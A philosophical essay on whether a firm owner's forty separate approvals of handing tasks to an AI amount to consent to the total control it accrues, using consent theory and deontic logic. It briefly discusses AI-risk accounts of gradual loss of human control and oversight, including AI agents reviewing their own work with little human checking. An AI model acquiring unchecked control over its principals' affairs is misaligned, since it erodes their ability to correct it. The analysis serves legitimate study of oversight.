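# Whether consent to each small handover to AI amounts to consent to the total

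## Small handovers, consent, and the question of the total

People and organisations that hand decisions to AI systems mostly do so one class of decision at a time. They try a system on something small, find that it works, and extend it to the next thing. Someone may freely and carefully approve each addition. Whether those approvals amount to consent to all the control the AI ends up with is a separate question. The philosophy of consent has as much to contribute to that question as the study of AI does.

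In a hypothetical case, the director and sole owner of a small firm buys an AI system and approves 40 handovers over two years. A handover is one act by which a principal (the person or group on whose behalf an AI decides, here the director) lets the AI decide a further class of matters. The first covers small invoices, and later ones cover the weekly rota, the choice of suppliers, the first screening of job applicants and other routine office work. Before each approval, the director reads an honest one-page description of the change, and she could refuse without losing anything. The AI then does the job about as well as whoever did it before. With the fortieth handover, it also starts writing the monthly reports, which are how she would find out if something had gone wrong with the other 39.

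By that point the AI picks a supplier, pays that supplier's invoices, and writes the report that would reveal an overpriced supplier. Accountants prefer to give those tasks to different people. The director handed over payments, then months later the choice of suppliers, then the reports. Together those decisions gave the AI all three tasks, though she never decided to combine them. The accumulated total is everything the AI now controls, including what it controls only because the tasks are combined.

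Did she consent to it? Nobody disputes the record. Forty approvals exist, and none of them had the total as its object. Write $C(x)$ for "the director consented to $x$", $h_1, \dots, h_{40}$ for the handovers and $T$ for the total. The record contains

$$C(h_1),\; C(h_2),\; \dots,\; C(h_{40})$$

and it does not contain $C(T)$. Anyone who holds that she consented to the total has to get $C(T)$ from somewhere: from the forty approvals alone, or from the approvals plus some further fact, such as the fairness of each step or her never having objected. And $T$ is more than the list of handovers, because it includes what they do in combination. Even a signature under the complete list might fall short of it.

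### Consent, legitimacy and benefit

Much of the confusion about cases like this comes from treating three questions as one: whether the principal consented to the total, whether the total is legitimate without her consent, and whether it is good for her. A director who is happy with her AI will tend to answer all three by pointing to the results, but the results mostly bear on the third.

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, describes a patient who benefits from something he refused. The patient, who has a broken nose, agrees to surgery to restore its function and expressly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up delighted. Sun concludes that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. The philosopher Eric Chwang, whom Sun is answering, would count the patient's delight as consent,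 because he holds that to consent is roughly to convey that one does not mind, whether before or after the event. But on that view, a patient who wakes up angry, and whose anger fades over some years, turns out not to have been wronged, which is hard to believe. If Sun is right about the surgeon, the director's satisfaction at the end of the second year cannot substitute for consent she never gave.

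People can also consent to things that don't benefit them. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, mention a client who authorises a broker to sell her shares. If the price doubles the next morning, she has made a bad decision, but the broker has done only what she permitted.

Legitimacy is harder to separate from consent, because in medicine consent is a large part of what makes an intervention legitimate. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult without her consent, even if it would help her, unless other people are in serious danger. But consent is not the only possible justification. Under an opt-out policy for organ donation, hospitals take organs from dead people who did not object while alive. Defenders often speak of "presumed consent",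 but according to the encyclopedia they do not need to, since they can argue instead that the great benefit to the recipient defeats the consent rights of the dead. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it does not depend on claiming that the dead consented.

Someone could defend the director's total in the same way, by arguing that a firm of that size cannot survive without the AI, or that little harm can come of it because she can cancel in any month. These would be reasons to find the total acceptable without anyone's consent, but they are not evidence that she consented to it.

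### Permissive consent and its conditions

The consent at issue is permissive consent, which releases people from duties, as Dougherty explains in *Consent* (2021). It makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Millum and Bromwich hold that a person's act is valid consent to something if and only if, by that act, she waives her right against it. The vendor would have wronged the director by switching on automatic payments from the firm's account without asking, but it does not wrong her once she approves them. Her approval releases the vendor, or whoever in the firm runs the system, so it does not matter here whether an AI can have duties. Consent also attaches to an act under a particular description, a feature known as referential opacity.

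Healey (2019) distinguishes permissive consent from consent to an authority such as a state, which lets the authority impose new duties on the person who consents. Most of the 40 handovers involve only permissive consent, but a few slightly resemble consent to an authority, since a supply contract that the AI makes obliges the firm to pay.

Such consent is valid only if the person is competent, meaning capable of making her own decisions, and acts voluntarily. For Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, acting voluntarily rules out coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Simmons also limits what a person can consent to, noting that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely somebody made it. The director's approvals of invoices and rotas meet all these conditions.

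How much a person must understand to consent is more contested. Millum and Bromwich argue that she need only understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. They worry about stronger requirements because nobody knows all the facts about an act, yet people can consent to experimental drugs whose effects the trial is meant to discover. Courts have sometimes required more. One legal standard listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant.

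When the director hands over the choice of suppliers, the minimal account requires her to know that the AI will be choosing suppliers. A reasonable-person standard would presumably also require her to know that the same AI already pays the invoices, because any sensible owner would want to know that. A demanding account of understanding therefore requires her to know part of the total at each step. It cannot require her to know all of it, because at the twelfth handover nobody knows what the thirtieth will be.

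The stakes complicate this further. Sun points out that a patient needs to know more before an operation than a customer does before a haircut. Each of the director's approvals concerned something minor and could meet a light standard, but the total is not minor, and no one ever checked whether she knew enough to agree to it.

The remaining condition is that the director can take her consent back. Sun argues for this condition from the case of a woman who tells her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a canyon swing if she cannot bring herself to jump. At the edge she begs him not to, but he pushes her anyway. On Sun's view he wrongs her, because she has revoked her earlier consent, even though she meant it to be irrevocable and is glad afterwards. Sun confines the argument to consent to what others do to one's body. A gift hands over property for good, and nobody thinks that is wrong. Handing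 over invoices and suppliers is more like giving a gift than like consenting to be pushed, so the argument does not directly apply to the director. Her power to revoke rests on the ordinary terms of delegation, under which an owner who gives somebody a task can take it away again.

Assume, then, that each of the 40 approvals meets every one of these conditions. The difficulty lies in getting from each to all.

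### Each of them, and all of them

When a removal man says he can carry the boxes in the hall, he could mean that he can carry each box separately, which is true, or that he can carry the whole stack at once, which is false. Logicians call the first reading distributive and the second collective.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) distinguishes distributive from collective predicates. A predicate is distributive if its meaning alone guarantees that it holds of some things if and only if it holds of each of them. "Is on the table" is distributive: if every apple is on the table, then the apples are on the table. Any other predicate is collective. "Form a circle" is collective because people can form a circle together although none of them forms one individually.

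"The director consented to the handovers" can be read distributively or collectively. The distributive reading, that she consented to each handover, is true by stipulation. The collective reading, that she consented to the handovers as a whole, is not stipulated. If "consented to" works like "is on the table", there is no separate question about the whole for her critics to raise. If it works like "can carry", forty true statements about individual handovers don't settle whether she consented to the whole.

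The shift between the readings is easy to miss because English does not mark it. An office manager who tells a new employee "she agreed to all of this" may mean that the woman gave each of the forty approvals, or that she also approved the total.

### What "control" means, and how it goes

Control is plainly collective, since none of the 40 handovers puts the AI in control of the firm but the 40 together might. Whether they do depends on what control is, and counting decisions is a poor way to measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of routes to catastrophe, describes meaningful human agency as the practical ability to shape consequential objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements governing the AI. It adds that this does not require people to supervise every action. By the same standard, the director of a firm has control to the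 extent that she can in practice set the aims, challenge the decisions and change the arrangement.

By this measure, a principal can delegate most of the work and still keep control. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one example. The human operator let AI agents write the software and do much of the technical review, but she decided what went into production and kept production data out of the agents' reach. She did not retrace every choice the agents made, but she did need to know what each reviewing mechanism had observed and what conclusions its output could support. This is only one case, and that sort of control is only as good as the reviewing mechanisms.

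The director has been less careful about what she handed over. She can still set aims. She can challenge a decision if she hears about it, but since the fortieth handover she has relied on the AI to tell her. She can cancel the contract, provided somebody in the firm still knows how to do the rota and which suppliers are good. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an arrangement in which a human keeps nominal authority over decisions but has little meaningful control over the outcome, and mostly serves to take the blame. A small firm may not have gone that far. The director still has all her formal power, but it is unclear how much of it she could use.

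Writers on AI risk describe a similar pattern at a much larger scale, and they tend to present each step as sensible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one way to lose control of AI, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. In this account, AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, go on to run departments and supply chains, and end up too entangled with the economy to switch off. Competition drives the process, because firms that hold back fall behind. That pressure bears on whether consent is voluntary, though a rival's lower costs are not obviously coercion or anything else on Simmons's list. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise allow that each decision to delegate could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge and revise what AI systems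 do. This is close to the argument known as gradual disempowerment, which holds that humanity could lose its influence without any single moment of defeat. Both accounts are conceptual descriptions of what could happen, and Sienicki and Sienicki say outright that dependence need not end in disempowerment.

The companies that build AI systems have published some evidence of the early stages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the delegation of AI research into execution, review and decision-making. Companies have delegated execution the most, and AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. Review is following, with Anthropic's automated monitors flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. Companies have delegated decision-making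 the least. Pistillo and colleagues put weight on Anthropic's figure that its AI "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. In their summary, they take it to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to AI agents. Their detailed account is more cautious and finds that people still set the overall direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The figures come from the companies themselves, which publish them voluntarily, each using its own measures.

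As in the director's firm, people hand over the work first and the checking later. Handing over the checking changes what all the earlier handovers amount to, because from then on an AI is also the main source of information about them.

None of these papers is about consent. They describe the individual steps as sensible or reasonable, and a step can be sensible even if nobody consented to it. But "the decisions were sensible" also has a distributive and a collective reading, and the worry in this literature is that each decision may be sensible while the decisions taken together are not.

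## What a single act of consent covers

The director would most simply have consented to the total if one of the forty approvals covered it. Whether any of them does depends on its scope, which Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) defines as the range of actions a person permits by giving consent. For example, in the seventeenth approval, about ten months in, the director read a page about how the AI would compare suppliers and agreed to let it choose them. She knew the AI was already paying the small invoices, but the page was only about choosing suppliers.

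She certainly permitted the AI to choose suppliers. It is less clear whether she permitted one system both to choose suppliers and to pay them. Only a very broad theory of what consent covers would show that in month ten she permitted everything the AI controlled in month twenty-four, though some theories are fairly broad.

### Consent and descriptions

The narrowest starting point comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she argues that consent is a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping. People consent first to a proposition describing what somebody will do, and only through it to the action itself. Like other such attitudes, consent is referentially opaque, meaning that a person can consent to something without consenting to what it entails or causes, if she does not see the connection.

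O'Neill's example is a scandal at Alder Hey, a British children's hospital. Some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue from their dead children later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs are made of tissue. O'Neill's earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), says that consent to a proposal also doesn't extend to its more specific aspects. It concludes that people consent to rather little in the informed and free way that matters.

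On this view, nobody can infer from the director's consent to a system that chooses that she consented to one that both chooses and pays. She could have put the two together in a few seconds, but people often don't. She may have had the combination clearly in mind and consented to it, but because of opacity, her approval alone does not settle whether she did. The total is even further from what she approved. It was not even a consequence of the seventeenth handover, except in the loose sense that success with suppliers made the eighteenth easier to approve.

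O'Neill resists the conclusion that the page should have been longer, because a description can always include more detail and a long enough one is too much for the reader to take in. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, also deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. O'Neill would rather give people a modest amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. The director had all three at the seventeenth handover, which is good evidence that nobody deceived or coerced her. For O'Neill, the point of asking for consent is to provide that assurance, but having it does not widen what the director consented to.

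The 2001 paper also discusses accumulation in large genetic databases, which hold more than any patient could grasp, so a patient's consent can't do much to justify the whole arrangement. O'Neill suggests splitting consent into two stages, in which the public consents to the system for collecting and using data, and individuals give a more limited consent to particular uses of their own data. That way, nobody has to infer consent to the system from consents to particular uses. The director consented forty times to particular uses of her AI, but nobody ever asked her about the system as a whole.

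### What a permission covers

Consent can permit an act with features the person doesn't know about. If it couldn't, it would permit almost nothing. Manson (2018), in a chapter also called *The Scope of Consent*, imagines a patient who lets a clinician take her blood with a syringe that, unknown to her, comes from Scotland. She did not agree to contact with a Scottish syringe, because nobody can agree to something in ignorance of it, but the clinician plainly doesn't wrong her. Manson concludes that agreeing to something is different from permitting it, and that a person can permit an act that has some feature without agreeing to an act with that feature.

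This gives an argument to anyone who thinks the director consented to the total. She may not have thought of the seventeenth handover as letting one system choose and pay, but it was, just as the syringe was Scottish. The fortieth approval seems to support the argument even more strongly, because switching on the monthly reports can also be truly described as completing the AI's control of the office. If permission covers an act under every true description of it, she permitted the completion of the total without noticing.

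Manson's explanation of the syringe mostly closes this opening. The syringe's origin doesn't matter because nobody needs permission to use Scottish things, whereas people do need permission to puncture someone's skin. For Manson, consent covers the otherwise forbidden acts that the consenter has the power to permit and intends to permit, when done by the people she intends to let do them. A feature can therefore go unnoticed harmlessly only if it doesn't need her permission in its own right. This test again gives the right result for the Alder Hey parents, since taking a child's organs needs permission under exactly that description.

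The question is whether giving one system both jobs is more like the Scottish syringe or the organs. Suppose an office manager, without asking the owner, put the clerk who chose the suppliers in charge of paying them too. An owner who was happy for the clerk to do either job could reasonably object to his doing both. That suggests the combination needs its own permission from her. The case is stronger for the total, since nobody may transfer the running of a firm to a machine without the owner's say. If the total does need her permission, she had to intend it for her consent to cover it. Someone could reply that once she has permitted every part, she has nothing left to object to, but that is a claim about how consents combine, not about what any one of them covers.

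The director could consent without foreseeing every detail. A woman who lends her camera consents to its use without knowing what pictures the borrower will take. People who give samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research, can permit studies that nobody has designed yet. Manson calls such consent broad but not open, because it doesn't permit the biobank to sell the data or pass it to the police. The director could have given broad consent too, by signing a page that let the AI take over any routine office task once it was ready. That single approval might have covered a good part of the total. But the seventeenth page was about suppliers, and the other thirty-nine were just as narrow.

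### Intention, communication and evidence

On Manson's account, what an act of consent covers depends on what the consenter intends. Dougherty's book compares the intention account with two rivals. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out these rivals using the case of someone who lends a friend her summer house. She has agreed to let him stay, but it is unclear whether he may also bring his dog.

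On the intention account, a person's consent permits someone else's act if and only if she intends to release him from his duty not to do it. The argument from autonomy for this account is that consent matters because it lets people control their own moral boundaries, and controlling whether they consent has little value unless they also control what they consent to. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the related view that consent is simply an attitude, which changes what others may do even if the person keeps it to herself.

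Dougherty objects to the intention account with cases of mistake. Suppose the owner tells her friend, "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. She seems to have consented to the Labrador, even if she privately meant to keep Labradors out. Woodard finds many of Dougherty's cases too contrived to produce a clear intuition, and adds that a defender of the intention account could say that the owner did not consent to the Labrador but that her friend is blameless for thinking she did.

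When she approved the seventeenth handover, the director intended to let the AI choose suppliers. She can't have intended the total, because nobody had yet proposed the other twenty-three handovers. Whether she intended one system to both choose suppliers and pay them depends on what she was thinking that morning. On this account, her consent can also be narrower than it looked. If she silently assumed that the bookkeeper would approve every new supplier before the AI paid it, her consent came with a restriction that nobody else knew about.

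The communication account removes that oddity. On this view, the friend may bring the dog only if the owner intends to permit it and he correctly understands her as permitting it. Its defenders argue that we do not really control what others do unless they act because of our consent. Millum and Bromwich similarly hold that the two parties must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. An awkward consequence is that a woman who leaves her neighbour a note offering him her car has not consented until he reads it.

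In month ten, the director and the vendor both understood that the AI would now choose suppliers. The vendor may have hoped to sell her much more, but she communicated no permission for that. The communication account also requires her to intend whatever she permits, so if her consent doesn't cover the total under the intention account, it can't under the communication account either.

Dougherty's own evidential account drops that requirement. It starts from the thought that consent is something the person who receives it can cite to the person who gave it, in order to justify what he did. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the resulting principle in full. An action falls within the scope of someone's consent at a given time if and only if:

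- she has given consent and has not revoked it;
- the reliable evidence available to the recipient sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent-giving behaviour to apply to that action;
- the evidence he would have after making the enquiries he ought to make also sufficiently supports it.

How much he ought to enquire depends on what is at stake.

Of the three accounts, this one could best support the claim that the director consented to the total. After two years there is plenty of evidence about the director, who has given forty approvals, refused nothing, and been generally satisfied. The principle also relies on the evidence available when it is applied, so the scope of an old approval can change as evidence comes in. Perhaps the seventeenth approval turns out to have covered everything, given the twenty-three that followed.

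Her being pleased with where she ended up doesn't show that she consented to the total, because it is little evidence of what she meant her approval in month ten to cover. Asking her would weaken the case for consent further, and the vendor ought to ask, since the running of the firm is at stake and the question takes five minutes. If he asks what she meant by approving the page on suppliers, she will tell him that she meant suppliers. She might add that she is happy for the AI to run everything, but then she is consenting to the total in that conversation, and the seventeenth approval still covered only suppliers.

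The reviewers doubt that evidence should have this role. Ichikawa takes Dougherty's case of a patient who agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. It is natural to say that the patient may have consented and the doctor should make sure. Dougherty's principle implies that the patient has not yet consented, and that the doctor can change this by studying how the patient talks, even if the patient does nothing more. Ichikawa prefers to separate whether someone consented from the duty to check. On this view, if a passing train drowns out your "yes" and your friend uses your yard anyway, he has been careless about your rights but has not violated them.

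Ichikawa also thinks the principle demands too much. In a xenophobic town, a surgeon with a foreign degree would have to find out whether each patient minded foreign degrees. If she didn't find out, the operation would fall outside the consent even of patients who didn't mind. Woodard finds it unclear why, on Dougherty's view, people can't consent by accident but can lack control over what their consent covers. Woodard also objects that people in a real dispute would need to weigh conventions, stakes, history and personality before they could say what anyone had permitted.

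These objections matter for the system that both chooses and pays. If the director meant to allow that system but the vendor couldn't tell, Dougherty's principle implies that she had not consented to it, while Ichikawa would say that she had and that the vendor should have checked. The disagreement doesn't affect whether she consented to the total, because she did not mean to permit it in month ten and there is no good evidence that she did.

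### Valid consent to something else

If she did not consent to what she has now, it does not follow that any of her forty approvals was invalid. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) show why in *Not What I Agreed To*, which is about deception in sex. In their central case, Evelyn agrees to sex with a condom, and Bryson, who lied about being willing to use one, secretly removes it. Tilton and Ichikawa think her consent was valid, but that it was consent to sex with a condom, and something else happened. Many philosophers would say instead that the lie invalidates her consent. But if Bryson had changed his mind after lying and kept the condom on, he would not have violated her consent, so she must have validly consented to something.

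The law draws a similar line between two kinds of fraud. In one, a lie gives someone a false reason to sign a contract, such as that the bank will take her house if she doesn't. In the other, she signs a contract believing it is a Christmas card. Tilton and Ichikawa think their central cases resemble the second kind, and that even there consent can be missing without deception. If you let a visitor in at the front door and he lets himself in again in the middle of the night, he has not deceived you, but you did not consent to the second visit.

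This account fits the director's case better than any theory that her consent was defective. Nobody lied to her and the pages were accurate, so she has no reason to disown any of her forty approvals. But she can still point out that none of the pages showed the total.

Tilton and Ichikawa's view also raises a doubt about whether the director's "yes" to the seventeenth handover covered letting the AI report on its own choices. In month ten the AI chose suppliers and a person wrote the monthly reports. Now the AI does both. Tilton and Ichikawa hold that social convention sets what an unqualified "yes" includes. Someone who agrees to a kiss at the end of a first date has agreed to a kiss on the lips, perhaps with a hand on her face. Anyone who wants something less usual has to say so. Accountants usually separate choosing suppliers from reporting, which suggests that permission to do the first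 assumes somebody else will do the second. But in a small office one trusted person may well do both, and the director herself approved the change to the reports. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that where conventions are unsettled, it may be indeterminate what a "yes" covers. Conventions about handing office work to AI are unsettled, so there may be no answer yet, even about a task that she approved by name.

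### One more, or no more

The theories discussed so far treat consent as a relation between a person and what she consents to. Hodges (2020), in the MIT dissertation *Consent and Concepts*, argues that the relation always has a third term, a set of alternatives, as preference does. "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until we know what he prefers it to.

Hodges uses this to explain cases in which a person seems both to have consented and not to have consented. A doctor offers a cancer patient radiation or nothing, and the patient agrees to the radiation. Later he learns that surgery would have worked as well and hurt far less. He consented to radiation rather than no treatment, but not to radiation rather than surgery or no treatment. In another case, a policeman who suspects a student of selling drugs tells her there may be a bomb in her flat, and she agrees to a search. She consented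 to a search for a bomb rather than a risk of death, but not to a search for drugs rather than no search.

Applied to the director, let $T_n$ be everything the AI controls after $n$ handovers, so that $T_0$ is nothing and $T_{40}$ is the total, and write $C(x;\,y)$ for "she consented to $x$ rather than $y$". The record then contains

$$C(T_1;\,T_0),\; C(T_2;\,T_1),\; \dots,\; C(T_{40};\,T_{39})$$

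and it does not contain $C(T_{40};\,T_0)$. Each approval compared one more handover with no more. At no point did she compare all of them with none.

A defender of the total can fairly claim that $T_{40}$ appears in the record, because at the last approval the director consented to the total rather than to the total without the monthly reports. But that is a small thing to have consented to. Someone who says yes to coffee after a long dinner has, in the same sense, consented to the dinner with coffee rather than the dinner without it.

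Hodges offers a model of how far $C(T_{17};\,T_{16})$ extends, but stresses that it is only a toy model. By consenting to $x$ rather than $y$, a person gives up her right to object in situations that are sufficiently similar to $x$ and more similar to $x$ than to $y$. If similarity is a matter of how many tasks the AI has, the total meets the second condition, since forty is closer to seventeen than to sixteen. It is therefore excluded only if it is not sufficiently similar to $T_{17}$. Hodges leaves open what counts as sufficient, but suggests in a note that this should ideally depend on how similar the alternatives are to each other. $T_{17}$ and $T_{16}$ are one handover apart, while the total is twenty-three handovers beyond $T_{17}$, so a standard of that kind would put the total well outside what she consented to. $T_{18}$ is harder to exclude, because it is only one handover beyond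 $T_{17}$.

One objection to the contrastive account is that it makes consent too easy to escape. There is nearly always an alternative that nobody mentioned, so a person who regrets an agreement could name one afterwards and deny that she consented relative to it. Hodges also accepts that the context can fix the alternatives differently from how the speaker intended, so she may not know what she has consented to. Anyone who uses the account therefore has to show that the extra alternative is relevant. That isn't hard in the director's case, because running the office without the AI was open to her throughout and is the obvious comparison with running it almost entirely through the AI.

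Hodges, whose main interest is political, argues that people who consent to something within an institution often take the institution for granted, and that their consent then justifies the thing only on condition that the institution is in place. The director's seventeenth approval likewise took the sixteen earlier handovers for granted, but she had approved those too, back to the first, which took none for granted. Whether forty comparisons, each between one arrangement and the next, add up to a comparison between the first arrangement and the last depends on how consents combine.

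## Whether separate consents combine into one

The director's forty comparisons add up to consent to the total only if consents combine by some rule. The obvious candidate is agglomeration, the rule that anyone who has consented to $A$ and has consented to $B$ has consented to $A$ and $B$ together:

$$C(A) \wedge C(B) \rightarrow C(A \wedge B)$$

Someone who accepts the rule can apply it 39 times to the director's record and derive a single consent to $h_1 \wedge h_2 \wedge \dots \wedge h_{40}$. This conjunction still falls a little short of $T$, but it is far closer to $T$ than anything she signed. On a contrastive view of consent, the rule would have to chain her comparisons together instead of joining the handovers, and it would need just as much defending.

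### Williams on "ought"

Philosophers know agglomeration mainly from a dispute about duty. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams considered people who have two duties and cannot carry out both. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen 2011) gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at seven. She ought to go to each place, so if "ought" agglomerates, she ought to go to both. But she can't, and if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, it is false that she ought to go to both.

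Williams escapes the contradiction by giving up agglomeration. He argues that someone who knows he is in Mary's position doesn't think he ought to do both things: "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them." "Can" and "can afford" don't agglomerate either. Mary can get to either place by seven, but not to both. In the essay *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’*, Alice can afford a Prius and can afford a Camry, but she can't afford both.

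Beirlaen thinks Williams went too far in rejecting agglomeration. If Mary's appointment at the airport is at ten, she can keep both promises and ought to do so. And if Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do some other service, and ought not to fight because he is a pacifist, then he ought to do the other service. That conclusion follows only if the two duties are combined. Beirlaen therefore keeps agglomeration only for duties that a person can carry out together. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* defends the rule without that restriction, but only for duties that already take every relevant consideration into account. It argues that anyone who fails to do both $A$ and $B$ has failed to do at least one of them, and so has acted wrongly.

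Consent gives permission, and permissions combine much less readily than duties. If consent worked like duty, even Beirlaen's restricted rule would combine the forty separate consents into consent to the total, because the AI can easily do all forty jobs at once.

### Two permissible things that are not permissible together

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes the difference precise. *Deontic Logic*, a textbook chapter, starts from possible worlds, which are complete histories of how things might go. A world is acceptable if nothing in it violates a relevant norm. Something is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, and permissible if it happens in at least one.

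Duties agglomerate because if $A$ happens in every acceptable world and $B$ does too, then both happen in every acceptable world. McNamara's survey, also called *Deontic Logic*, lists agglomeration for duties among the theorems of the standard system. The same reasoning fails for permission, because the world that makes $A$ permissible need not be the world that makes $B$ permissible.

Two worlds are enough to show this. Let $A$ be "the AI chooses the suppliers" and $B$ be "the AI pays them", and suppose the firm follows the accountants' rule that no one may do both.

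| Acceptable world | AI chooses suppliers ($A$) | AI pays them ($B$) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | yes | no | no |
| $w_2$ | no | yes | no |

If $P$ means "it is permissible that", then $P(A)$ is true because of $w_1$ and $P(B)$ is true because of $w_2$, but $P(A \wedge B)$ is false because neither world contains both. Beirlaen's restriction would not help here, because a third world in which the AI does both jobs is possible, just not acceptable. The same logic applies when parents tell a child she may have cake or ice cream, which usually means she may have either but not both.

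The result bears on consent because valid consent makes acts permissible. Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity* describes this claim as nearly universally accepted. If the director's approvals did only this, they made it permissible for the AI to choose suppliers and permissible for it to pay them. Concluding that it was permissible for the AI to do both requires another premise.

But the model cannot show that the director did not consent to the combination. It contains a rule against combining the two jobs only because the example stipulates one, and whether she objects to the combination is the point in dispute. Permissibility in the model also depends on all the norms that apply, while her consent removes only her own objection. If the firm's bank forbade the combination, it would be impermissible even if she had asked for it in writing. Consent might also follow its own rules. Perhaps someone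 who consents to each of two things, with both clearly in mind, has consented to both together.

### What passes from parts to wholes

Concluding that the total is fine because each handover was fine is often a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole has a property just because its parts have it. Some inferences from parts to whole are correct, such as concluding that a chair is wooden because all its parts are.

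According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst in *The fallacies of composition and division*, we can safely infer that a whole has a property of its parts only if the property meets two requirements. It must be absolute, meaning that people can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. Being wooden meets both requirements. Being light is not absolute, because people judge parts against other parts and machines against other machines, so a machine made entirely of light parts may be heavy. Being poisonous is absolute but depends on structure, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but combine to make table salt, which is not. Being world-class meets neither requirement, so a football team made up of eleven world-class players may not be a world-class team.

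A machine's weight is the sum of its parts' weights, however they are assembled, though a machine made of light parts need not be light. Harmlessness is harder to infer from the parts, because many small harms can add up to a large one and because it also depends on how the parts are combined. *Distributive Fallacy*, a Palomar College teaching page, attributes the problem to emergent properties, which belong to a whole because its parts interact. For example, a carburettor in perfect working order is no use in the wrong car.

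Suppose each of the director's forty pages truthfully described the change as low-risk. She still can't conclude that the total is low-risk, for two reasons, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how much each matters.

### Forty small risks and 780 pairs

Say that each handover has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

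$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. An owner who would shrug at 1% might well want a meeting about 33%.

The failures may not be independent, because one system does all forty jobs and a single fault could affect many of them. If the jobs could only fail all together, the chance of any failure would still be only 1%, but that failure would take down the whole office. If no two failures ever coincided, the chance of at least one would be 40%. She can't tell from the forty pages which of these situations she is in, because each page describes only one handover.

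The same calculation applies to the approvals. All forty are valid by stipulation in the example, but an outsider looking at a real firm could not be certain of that. If he is 99% sure of each one, because the owner may occasionally have been tired or skimmed the page, and if such lapses are independent, he should be only about 67% sure that all forty were valid. A reader's comment on *Agglomeration of 'Ought'* applies this calculation to duties, saying that someone who is 95% sure of each of two duties should be about 90% sure of both. *Putting oughts together* distinguishes two senses of "ought", arguing that consistent duties agglomerate but expectations don't. In an office of 26 people who each take a sick day about once a month, each person ought to be at work today, in the sense that one should expect to see them, but it doesn't follow that one should expect to see all 26.

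Interactions are harder to estimate than separate risks. Forty handovers form

$$\binom{40}{2} = \frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

pairs, and nearly all of them are harmless. Nothing much can happen between the weekly rota and the small invoices. But if only one pair in a hundred matters, that makes about eight pairs that matter, and none of the forty pages was about a pair. The overpriced supplier takes a group of three handovers to go unnoticed, and there are 9,880 groups of three.

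A vendor could list the new pairs that each handover creates and point out the few that deserve attention, though the director's vendor never did. The seventeenth handover creates 16 new pairs and the fortieth creates 39, so the task is more manageable than it sounds if the vendor starts early.

People knowingly accept operations with worse odds than one in three, so a large risk does not show that consent was missing. The sums matter because they show how little the director could learn about the total from her pages. She could have worked out the 33% herself if the pages had included the 1%, but she could not have worked out the interactions by adding up anything in them.

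### Consent that holds whatever else has gone before

Someone who thinks the director consented to the total can answer most of this by looking again at what she approved. In the two-world model, the AI may choose suppliers only if it does not pay them. Her pages contain no such condition on her approval of the choice of suppliers. Suppose all her consents were unconditional, so that each held regardless of what else she had already handed over or might hand over later.

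The argument then goes by induction. Before the first handover, the AI does nothing and nobody has wronged her. Suppose that $n$ handovers are in place and nobody has wronged her. The next one does not wrong her, because she permitted it regardless of what else was in place. It also gives her no complaint about the earlier ones, because she permitted those regardless of what came afterwards. So nobody has wronged her with $n+1$ handovers in place, and repeating this step extends the conclusion to all forty. The argument proceeds step by step, like a sorites argument, but it relies on what she permitted at each step, not on each step being too small to matter.

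Unconditional permission also rules out the two-world model. If $w_1$ is acceptable, and the AI may pay suppliers whatever else it does, then a world in which it does both is also acceptable.

The argument also has some force outside the office. The owner of a large garden might tell forty acquaintances, one at a time, that they may camp there on any night, no matter who else has come. If all forty turn up on the same Saturday, she may be appalled, but it would be hard for her to say that any one of them, or the group as a whole, was trespassing.

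The argument's conclusion is that nobody has wronged the director, which is different from saying that she consented to the total. She might have permitted the total piece by piece without ever agreeing to it. Showing that nobody wronged her could be enough for a defender, since the point of permissive consent is to remove the wrong. Critics can resist the argument either by denying that her consents were unconditional or by finding something in the total that the forty consents did not cover.

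### Whether the consents carried an unspoken condition

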